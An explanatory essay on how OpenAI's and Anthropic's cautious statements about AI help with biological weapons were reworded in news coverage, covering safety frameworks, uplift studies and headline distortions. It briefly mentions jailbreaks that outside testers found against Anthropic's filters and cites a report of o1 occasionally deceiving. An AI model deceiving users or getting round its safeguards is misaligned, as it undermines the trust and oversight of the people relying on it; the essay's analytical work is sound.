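# How cautious AI developer statements about biological weapons were retold in headlines and testimony

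## What do AI developers' safety documents say about biological weapons?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, test whether their strongest AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they publish much of what they find. Journalists, witnesses and legislators often restate those findings in stronger terms. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and carry out tasks for the user. In the safety document for the launch, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking precautions anyway. The headline of *Fortune*'s report on the launch (Nolan, 2025) was that OpenAI warned the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development".

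Nolan quoted OpenAI's caution further down in the article, but the headline presented an unproven ability as a real one. To judge a change like that, readers need to know what kind of document OpenAI's sentence comes from and what the company's risk levels mean.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's (2024) card for o1, a model from December 2024, covers weapons along with training data, invented facts, social bias and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also has sections on flattery and deception, and the company's judgement on biology takes up one paragraph of the introduction.

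A safety framework is a developer's standing policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, ideally before the developer has a model with those capabilities. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Words such as "medium" and "High" in a system card are therefore technical terms defined in a separate document, which someone reading a news story about the card will probably never open.

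At OpenAI and Anthropic, people decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by weighing mixed evidence, rather than relying on a single test score. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which also considers how far it can trust the tests. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work with outside experts. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the committee's recommendation. If the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the equivalent decision.

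### The levels and what they mean

In 2024 OpenAI was working under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had four levels of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company described the boundaries from "medium" upwards as speculative. In April 2025 it dropped "low" and "medium", saying that those levels had played no operational part in its work, and rewrote the remaining two. Anthropic's thresholds for 2025 appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

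| Framework | Level | Ability that defines it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Release allowed |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Medium | Existing experts become better able to create a known threat | Release allowed |
| OpenAI, 2023 | High | People with basic training in a relevant field become able to create a threat, or an expert can develop a new one | Development may continue, but no release |
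| OpenAI, 2023 | Critical | Anyone can create a known threat, an expert can develop a highly dangerous new one, or the model and its equipment do the whole job without people | No further development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High | Novices get help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment do the whole job without people | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
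| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN-3 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining weapons and deploying them | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN-4 | Substantial help for the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 safeguards expected |

In the 2023 version, the consequences depended on a model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards, so a "medium" on that scale reflected both the model's ability and its safeguards. In the 2025 version, "High" describes ability alone, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. OpenAI can release a High model if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

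OpenAI's risk levels depend partly on who gets help from the model. "Medium" concerned experts, and OpenAI considered the risk limited because experts already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose. The 2025 version of "High" concerns novices. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background, so neither company means an average member of the public. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, calls the two concerns "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement".

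Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than with other tools, so it depends heavily on which tools are used for comparison. For its High threshold, OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to what was available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A model could therefore count as giving uplift even if a rival's chatbot would give the same help. In 2023, OpenAI's examples of existing resources were textbooks and search engines.

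Two of Anthropic's terms can be confused in a different way. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards, while the CBRN-3 threshold is the ability that makes them compulsory. Some of the safeguards protect the deployed model against persistent attempts at misuse, mainly by using separate AI systems to check its inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft by criminals and other non-state groups. A model can be called "an ASL-3 model" because it has these safeguards, whether or not it has the ability in the CBRN-3 definition.

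Anthropic (2026) lists a complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The companies' statements from 2024 and 2025 therefore have to be read against the definitions in force at the time.

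### Four kinds of statement in one document

A system card and its framework contain at least four kinds of statement about biological weapons, and they often stand next to each other.

OpenAI's definition of its High threshold begins, "The model can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance", and goes on to mention novices and known threats. In OpenAI's table, this describes a hypothetical model, but because it is written in the present tense, it reads as a report on a real one when quoted outside that table. Nolan, for example, told readers that OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High and explained that this "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices.

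The documents also report test results, which describe what a model did on a particular set of tasks and rarely all support the same conclusion. For the o1 system card, OpenAI gave 108 questions about faults in published laboratory protocols to models and to 19 scientists with doctorates. Every model scored below the median scientist, who got 42%. On a multiple-choice test of know-how that seldom appears in print, o1 beat the median expert score of 57% but stayed below the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Quoting only the first test could make o1 look weak and quoting only the second could make it look alarming, but neither measures whether a person could make a weapon.

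OpenAI's summary of o1's biology results combines a result, a classification (the committee's decision about which level and safeguards apply) and a forecast about future models in a few lines. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, decided that this met its medium threshold, and wrote that the ability might be "a leading indicator of future developments". It also wrote that the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill.

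Forecasts are probably the easiest of the four to misread, since a small change of tense turns them into findings. In the introduction to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. In the next sentence it predicted "systems that will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". Quoting the prediction without the finding before it, and leaving out "soon", reverses OpenAI's account of what its models could do in April 2025.

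### Below the threshold, above it, or undetermined

After testing a model, a developer can reach one of three verdicts. The first is that the model is below the threshold. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, its first under the 2025 framework, OpenAI reported that neither model reached High in any category. The second is that the model is above the threshold. A clear example is from cybersecurity, where OpenAI had written that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level. After more testing, it announced in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, that it now believed Astra "meets" that threshold.

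A developer may also be unable to tell whether its model meets a threshold. It can then make a precautionary classification, which means applying the threshold's safeguards anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 under precautionary classifications, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's rules require the company to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The case for this rule is that unnecessary safeguards would block some legitimate questions and use some extra computing power, but the company could remove them later. Leaving safeguards off a model that does meet the threshold could result in mass casualties. Anthropic also explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary,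 and to start finding their faults early.

Because of this policy, "undetermined" and "above" look nearly identical from the outside. Both verdicts lead to the same safeguards, and OpenAI gives both the same label, High. Readers can tell which verdict the company reached only from the sentence around the label. When Anthropic announced the Opus 4 safeguards, it said the higher standard applies if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

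Saying "we cannot rule out that the model meets the threshold" is different from saying that it does. No responsible developer can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to build a weapon with the model's help. Developers instead test the model on questions and partial tasks that a novice would have to master along the way. If a model does badly on these, the developer can infer with some confidence that it would fail at the whole task. Doing well does not show that it would succeed, because the tests leave out much of what makes building a weapon hard. Anthropic's expert advisers described the processes involved as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, usually with one or more steps where people get stuck.

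So as models improve, a developer loses its evidence that they are safe well before it has evidence that they are dangerous. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote to its 2025 policy, warning of a possibly "substantial period" in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but still could not rule out the risk. It later added that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold.

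When a developer writes that it "cannot rule out" that a model meets a threshold, it means that its tests did not settle the question. If novices with the model later turned out to do no better than novices with a search engine, "the model meets the threshold" would have been false, but "we could not rule it out" would still have accurately described what the company knew at the time. Readers also can't infer a probability from the phrase, because a developer could honestly use it whether it put the chance at one in twenty or at better than even.

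The phrase is still informative. Anthropic had been satisfied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous leading model, was far enough below the threshold. When a company can no longer show the same for a new model, that model is usually more capable, and the change is worth reporting.

### Tests on versions the public cannot use

Most of the worrying results in these documents come from test versions of models that are not for sale. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a test made of such requests, even if it knows the answers. Developers therefore measure capability on a "helpful-only" model, which has the refusals removed. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a version with a negligible rate of refusals, and in the o1 card the company labelled such versions "pre-mitigation". Anthropic reasons that a model could be jailbroken or its weights stolen, so it should know what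 an attacker would get if the protections failed. Both companies also allow for the possibility that their tests underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because outsiders may find better ways of drawing out those abilities than its own testers did.

For o1, OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare the model's answers with answers by human experts. The pre-mitigation version won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy. OpenAI gave no overall figure for the released version, because that version consistently refused to answer at some stages of the test. The result therefore supports the claim that o1 gives more accurate answers than experts only for the pre-mitigation version, which ChatGPT's customers never had.

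The published ratings do not always show the difference between a model before safety mitigations and the version released to the public. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group gave the released o1 the same risk levels as the pre-mitigation version "to err on the side of caution". The released model's "medium" rating was therefore partly a precaution.

Refusals and filters also fail sometimes. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks against its ASL-3 filters, and that it had identified fixes. A claim about what the public can get from a model therefore needs evidence about both the model's underlying ability and how well its protections hold. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) covers both. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards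 switched on. On a test of requests that a model ought to refuse, an early variant without the external filters rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every time, and the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

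## How can a reader tell whether a retelling changed the meaning?

A reader can check a retelling by comparing it with the developer's own sentence on every point that could alter the meaning. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared about 800 research findings with news reports or tweets about them and found a different level of certainty in 60% of the pairs. For statements about biological weapons, seven points are worth checking.

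| Point | What to ask | A change that alters the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Has the developer established the claim, or only failed to exclude it? | "We cannot rule out" becomes "can" |
| Who gets help | Experts, novices or anyone? | "Experts" becomes "people" |
| Task | Finding information, planning, or making a weapon? | "Answer questions about" becomes "build" |
| Threat | Already known, or new? | "Reproduce a known threat" becomes "invent a pathogen" |
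| Version tested | Helpful-only, or the one on sale? | "The research version" becomes "ChatGPT" |
| Time | The present, or a forecast? | "Will soon" becomes "can" |
| Kind of statement | Definition, test result, decision or forecast? | "We are treating it as High" becomes "it is High" |

Some of these changes matter more than others. A June article in Fortune (2025) summarised an OpenAI warning about its next models as extending to "individuals with no scientific background". OpenAI's definition of a novice requires a basic technical background, so the summary applied the warning to a much larger group of people. Leaving out that a test covered only known threats does less harm, provided the writer doesn't then mention new ones.

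### How the wording goes wrong

OpenAI said of ChatGPT agent that it did not have definitive evidence that "this model could meaningfully help a novice". The quoted words also form a complete sentence. If a writer quotes them exactly but leaves out the opening, readers will think OpenAI was asserting something it had said it lacked definitive evidence for.

"Cannot rule out" is harder still, because it contains two negatives that a reader might wrongly cancel to get "the model can". The phrase means only that the company's tests did not settle the question, and so does "no definitive evidence that". A retelling changes the meaning if it turns either phrase into "the model can" or "the model can't".

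Readers may forget a negation even when the writer keeps it. Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017), in *There was not, they did not*, played students a one-minute description of a house that mentioned six objects as present and six as absent. The memory test also included six unmentioned objects. Students who took the test a week later marked an average of 3.0 absent objects as present, but only 1.8 unmentioned ones. Students who took it immediately showed no such gap. A follow-up, *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item*, reports the same false recall when the speaker only implies that something is absent. Maciuszek and Polczyk left open whether the negation caused the errors or whether mentioning an object was enough. The study also tested memory for household objects, so it only hints at how people might remember a denial about weapons.

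"Treated as" leads to a different error, which is mistaking a precaution for a finding. An instructor who says "treat every gun as loaded" isn't claiming that any particular gun is. "Classified as" is more ambiguous, since it can report either a decision or a discovery, as when a biologist classifies an animal as a mammal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent "as having" High capability, which sounds like a discovery, but its next sentence said more carefully that OpenAI believed there was "a risk" that the agent could help novices.

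A retelling can change the meaning of a definition by dropping its condition. The technology site BGR kept the condition when it explained OpenAI's framework: "a model that meets a High capability threshold could provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Nolan's explanation of "High" in *Fortune* left it out. The meaning also changes if a policy decision is retold as evidence of what a model can do. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI was explaining a policy when it wrote that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological incident before settling on safeguards.

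### Short versions and false ones

Every headline leaves something out, so an omission alone is weak evidence that the meaning changed. A useful test is to imagine someone who reads the retelling first and the source afterwards. The retelling changed the meaning if the source would make that reader correct a belief they got from the retelling, rather than just add detail to it.

The headline of Jackson (2025), *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, keeps the meaning of OpenAI's warning. It omits novices and thresholds, but "next" and "may" preserve the forecast and its uncertainty. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is also fair. It condenses a range of preliminary tests into the statement that AI systems "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, and adds that the evidence is "limited and contested".

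A headline and its article can differ in accuracy, as in *Fortune*'s report on ChatGPT agent. People who read only the headline miss any accurate wording further down, but an inaccurate headline does not make the article false.

### A worked example: GPT-4 in January 2024

The test results for GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the start of 2024, are good practice for checking a retelling against its source, even though the model is long out of date, because OpenAI published the numbers and many outlets retold them within a day or two.

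OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Fifty had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other 50 had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Each person completed five research tasks in writing, without making anything. There was one task for each stage from the first idea to the release of a known biological agent. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

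The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points on the 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts gained more, but the study can't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of the version they used. OpenAI fixed this for a later model by randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the standard model or a research-only one, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

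In the GPT-4 study, OpenAI found no clear effect on originality, time taken or how difficult people found the tasks. It also suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from the length of chatbot answers, since people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find.

None of the gains was statistically significant. A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so a researcher who runs 50 tests on a useless product should expect two or three "significant" results by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.1% for 50 tests. OpenAI tested every measure separately, for each task and for experts and students, and applied this correction. In a footnote, OpenAI said the difference would have been significant if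 it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

In its summary, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", and that this uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". The first phrase changes the task, because the participants had looked for information and had not created a threat. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the phrase might be an overstatement for this reason. Bloomberg quoted a slightly different sentence from the researchers, about "uplift in information acquisition", which fits the experiment better.

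### What the headlines did with it

Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* replaced a small effect with what sounds like a low probability of harm. OpenAI's study measured how much GPT-4 improved people's answers and did not estimate the chance that anyone would make a weapon. The Verge's *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* and Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) made the change explicit. A small effect differs from a small chance of a large effect, just as a pill that slightly lowers everyone's blood pressure differs from one that cures one patient in a hundred.

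*GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), from the news site Semafor, got the size of the effect right but changed the task from finding information to creating a weapon. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* made the same change when it reported the experts' 0.88-point increase as an "8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon". The participants created no bioweapon, and 0.88 points is 8.8% of the ten-point scale, not an 8.8% increase. A rise from 5 to 5.88, for example, is an increase of nearly 18%. Later in the article, Gizmodo did report OpenAI's warning that information alone is not enough to create a threat.

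Bloomberg, The Verge and Gizmodo all reported that the participants with GPT-4 had the unrestricted version, but only the experts did. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, attributed a slight gain in accuracy to the students alone, though the experts' gain was more than three times as large. OpenAI also generalized too far from its study of one model when it wrote on X, in a post Silicon Republic reproduced, that "current models" were at most mildly useful for this kind of misuse.

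DailyAI also covered the same study, under the alarming headline *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). The "you" is wrong for almost every reader, because the article explains that the possible advantage applied to someone with a doctorate in biology, laboratory experience and a version of GPT-4 without safeguards.

### The case that OpenAI understated its data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thought the study should worry people more than OpenAI's summary suggested. His main objection was to the Bonferroni correction. Marcus argued that it suits a researcher who searches through many unrelated results without a hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. A single test of that question gives a significant result, as OpenAI's own footnote implies.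 The Verge also noted the footnote and wrote that the study seemed to understate GPT-4's advantage. But it reported that GPT-4 gave participants a "statistically significant" advantage overall, which presented OpenAI's conditional "would be" as a finding.

Marcus is right that a single planned test of accuracy would have needed no correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI had set out to measure five things, and it is less clear that it should have chosen that one test afterwards, since such corrections are meant to prevent researchers from picking the most striking result. Marcus proposed a larger study of experts with a single test that the researchers register in advance.

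Marcus's other figures are weaker. OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, and on all five tasks more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it, and Marcus wrote that experts might be "four times more likely to succeed". Even if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five high scorers would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. "Succeed" is also too strong, because OpenAI treated 8 as a level for concern and wrote that in principle only a 10 would mean success.

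The data suggest that GPT-4 may have helped experts, but they don't show that it did. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) keeps both points, reporting that experts with GPT-4 had improved their accuracy scores, "albeit, not statistically significantly".

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

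Quartz began its report by saying that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. A few lines later it quoted OpenAI's view that the research version "may increase experts' ability" to find such information. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ran the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and said the study found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". It then listed all four score gains correctly.

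Both outlets read "not significant" as "no effect", but a small study can miss a real effect. With 25 people in each group, a model would have to raise the average score by about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary) for an uncorrected test to detect the effect four times out of five. With a correction for 50 tests, the figure rises above 1.1. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. The study therefore doesn't support the "at most" in OpenAI's summary either, because a test that misses moderate effects can't show that the effect is no more than "mild".

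To show that an effect is small, researchers have to decide beforehand how large an effect would worry them, then show that the real one is smaller. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach, called equivalence testing, in place of claims of "no significant difference". It also warns that strict statistical corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks", which matters because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. OpenAI raised the same concern about missed risks in its 2024 study.

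A finding of no "material" uplift does not necessarily mean that a model provides little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. By that standard, a study with too few participants will usually find no material uplift, whatever the model can do. Gupta and colleagues were careful to write of "confirmed" material uplift.

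The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is less careful. Beam's developers ran a trial to see whether their model gave novices more help with planning than a rival model, Kimi K3. They acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant and that its small sample contained a significant outlier. They wrote that they could therefore "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", but the small sample was a reason to leave open whether either model does.

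## How did OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1 become "can create bioweapons"?

Eight months after the inconclusive GPT-4 study, OpenAI reported a firmer result. On Thursday, September 12, 2024, it released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models in its o1 series, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In the system card, OpenAI rated them "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had rated GPT-4o, released earlier that year, "low", and had never released a model rated "medium" in this category. By the following Monday, the Indian news outlet Firstpost had reported in a headline that o1 "can create bioweapons".

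### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's main biology finding was that the two models "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", a capability that met the company's medium threshold. Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?* quoted the sentence in full. OpenAI called the risk "limited" because such experts already know a great deal. It also wrote that the models do not enable non-experts to create a threat, because doing so takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

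The statement about non-experts kept the rating from going higher. If o1 had enabled someone with only an introductory university course in biology to create a threat, it would have been a "high" model, which OpenAI could not have released without further safeguards. (The LessWrong post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* disputes whether the company's tests supported the reassurance about novices.)

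Under OpenAI's framework, a model rates "medium" if it provides "meaningfully improved assistance that increases ability for existing experts" to create a known CBRN threat. The card's finding about o1 is narrower because it concerns planning a threat rather than creating one. The finding is still compatible with the definition, since OpenAI's examples of such assistance include plans and unwritten know-how, and a model could therefore qualify by improving one part of an expert's work. But a reporter explaining the rating could now use either official description, and the one in the framework sounded worse.

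OpenAI expressed no doubt that o1 met the threshold for its rating. It wrote that the models "can" help and that this "meets" the threshold, so the rating was not precautionary, unlike the one it later gave ChatGPT agent. Journalists therefore had no "cannot rule out" to omit. The statement was cautious only in specifying who gets help, with what task, and with which kind of threat.

### The *Financial Times* and "meaningfully improved"

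The *Financial Times* covered the rating the day after the launch, and the technology site Slashdot circulated the opening of its report, *OpenAI Acknowledges New Models Increase Risk of Misuse To Create Bioweapons* (2024). According to the first sentence, OpenAI had acknowledged that its latest models "meaningfully" increased the risk of someone misusing AI to create biological weapons.

OpenAI had said that risk went up. The rating had risen from low to medium, and the company wrote in the card's conclusion that o1's new capabilities "also increase certain types of risk", a line quoted in DailyAI's *o1 is smarter but more deceptive with a "medium" danger level* (2024). But "acknowledges" sounds like a reluctant admission, and OpenAI had published the rating itself on launch day. The word "meaningfully" is a bigger problem, because in the framework it describes how much better the model's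 assistance is, not the increase in risk. A model could give experts much better help while adding little risk if few experts want to build a weapon, which is roughly what OpenAI had argued when it called the risk limited.

The newspaper also explained what "medium" meant. According to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, OpenAI had said the technology "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to create bioweapons. The quoted words could have come from o1's test results, the framework or a spokesperson.

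The newspaper's wording almost certainly comes from the framework, which has the exact words "meaningfully improved" just before "experts" and "create". The test results contain a similar phrase, that o1-preview and o1-mini "meaningfully outperformed GPT-4o" on questions about laboratory protocols. In a multiple-choice test about faulty protocols, GPT-4o scored 57%, a near-final version of o1-preview 74.5% and the final version 81%. But those figures compare one model with another, and no expert used the models to create or even plan anything. A spokesperson may have given the newspaper the framework's definition, which would explain why it attributed the sentence to the company, but the wording would still come from a definition OpenAI had published nine months before it released o1.

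The newspaper had better grounds for using OpenAI's definition of "medium" than Nolan had for explaining "High" in the same way in *Fortune*'s report on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had not established that ChatGPT agent met the "High" threshold, but it had said that o1 met the "medium" one. The definition therefore applied to o1, and most of the newspaper's sentence follows from OpenAI's own documents.

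Even so, the sentence changed the meaning on two of the seven points. It omitted "known", which left open the possibility that o1 could help with new weapons, and it changed planning to creating. Someone who read only the article would be misled about what the models had been found to do. I think OpenAI is partly to blame for the second change, because it wrote a threshold about creating weapons and then declared it met based on a finding about planning.

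The *Financial Times* also noted that "medium" was the highest risk rating OpenAI had ever given its models. That is less alarming in context, because OpenAI's framework allowed it to release only models rated "medium" or below.

### From the newspaper report to the headline

Benzinga, a financial news site, published its version the following week and credited the *Financial Times*. It disclosed that it produced the article partly with an AI tool, Benzinga Neuro, and that its editors reviewed the text. The article opens with OpenAI acknowledging that o1 "could potentially be misused for creating biological weapons". This is softer than the newspaper's opening, but it omits the comparison with earlier models, which was the news. Without that comparison, the statement applies to almost any source of biological knowledge.

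Benzinga repeated the newspaper's explanation of "medium", which mentioned experts but left out the references to planning and to a known threat. Benzinga did not restore them from the system card. Its headline also left out experts and mentioned only a "Bioweapons Creation Risk".

The strongest wording came on September 16, in Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024). The article covers much the same ground as the *Financial Times* report without crediting it. Firstpost explains the rating by saying that the models "now enable experts to develop bioweapons more effectively". It drops the quotation marks around OpenAI's words and the attribution to the company, so a paraphrased definition reads as a fact about o1, though the sentence still refers to experts.

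OpenAI had described a model that helps someone plan, but Firstpost's headline said the model itself could create the weapon. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, a model that could do the whole job without people would be "critical", two levels above "medium", and the company's rules would have stopped its development. Yet the headline continues, "comes with 'medium risk' accepts AI giant", so Firstpost reported OpenAI as admitting to an ability that contradicts the rating in the same headline.

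The headline may mean only that people can use o1 to create bioweapons. Even on that reading, it extends OpenAI's claim from experts to everyone, and OpenAI had specifically said that the models do not enable non-experts to do this.

| Version | Who gets help | Task | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's finding about o1 | Experts | Planning | Known |
| OpenAI's definition of "medium" | Experts | Creating | Known |
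| *Financial Times*, headline | Not stated | Creating | Not limited |
| *Financial Times*, explanation of the rating | Experts | Creating | Not limited |
| Benzinga, explanation of the rating | Experts | Creating | Not limited |
| Firstpost, explanation of the rating | Experts | Developing | Not limited |
| Firstpost, headline | Nobody, since the model acts | Creating | Not limited |

The other four points matter less in this case. OpenAI itself used the verb "can" and its finding was about the present, so the headline could be wrong without changing the certainty or the tense. Several outlets shortened "o1-preview and o1-mini" to "o1", but this did little harm because OpenAI wrote that its evaluations applied to the whole o1 family. The *Financial Times* did change the kind of statement when it used a definition to describe what o1 had done for experts.

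### Reports that stayed closer to the card

Other journalists worked from the card and kept its caveats in articles that were not much longer. In *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, The Decoder reported that the models can help experts with operational planning for replicating known biological threats. It also included OpenAI's reason for calling this "only" a medium risk, and the statement about non-experts. The headline is accurate too. "Classifies" presents the rating as the company's decision, and the mention of persuasion, the other category in which o1 scored "medium", makes it harder to mistake the rating for a special warning about weapons.

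Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, quoted the finding in its September 13 issue. The quotation was about as long as the *Financial Times*'s paraphrase, so lack of space does not explain why the paraphrase left out the qualifiers.

The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* was published on September 17, the day William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed o1 in Senate testimony. It called the rating "perhaps more alarming" than the model's lies, but described it carefully, keeping OpenAI's points that o1 could help experts with planning and that laboratory skills were still needed. It replaced OpenAI's "help" with the stronger "valuable insight", a comparatively small change.

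Sherwood News quoted OpenAI's system card but still misstated it. Its subheading, that o1 "can help experts plan biological threats", is a good summary, and the article printed OpenAI's sentence about a "known" threat. But the next paragraph said the model "only helps really smart experts make novel biological threats", which replaced "known" with "novel" and planning with making. Under the 2023 framework, enabling an expert to develop a novel threat was one of the two ways to reach "high", so Sherwood News had accidentally described a model that OpenAI's rules would have barred from release. The article also turned o1's cybersecurity rating into a "low risk" of someone using the model for attacks. The ratings covered what a model could do, and OpenAI had not estimated how likely anyone was to use it that way.

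The retellings also narrowed OpenAI's reassurance about non-experts. Kelsey Piper wrote in *The power of think, then answer* (2024), a newsletter for Vox, that o1 could not walk "a complete beginner" through developing a deadly pathogen. DailyAI wrote of "an amateur", and Sherwood News of "the average person". OpenAI's word, "non-experts", also covers biology students, who matter here because help for people with basic training would have raised the rating to "high". A reader of these three versions would learn that o1 was no use to a complete outsider, but not that OpenAI had also ruled out useful help for an undergraduate. Piper did discuss students later, as an explicit hypothetical about future AI.

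DailyAI also reported "a nontrivial uplift" in o1's "ability to perform lab tasks", but in the tests the model only answered questions about laboratory work.

### What OpenAI and outside scientists told reporters

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was being particularly "cautious" in how it introduced o1 because of the model's advanced capabilities. She said specialists in several scientific fields had tried to find the model's limits, and that it did far better than its predecessors on overall safety measures. Benzinga's headline put "cautious" directly after the bioweapons risk, which makes the caution look like a response to that risk alone.

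OpenAI gave Business Insider a calmer account, saying that o1-preview was safe under the Preparedness Framework and rated medium on a "cautious scale". Both this statement and Murati's remark are consistent with the system card, but a reader who saw only her remark beside a headline about bioweapons would probably have been more worried than one who saw only the statement.

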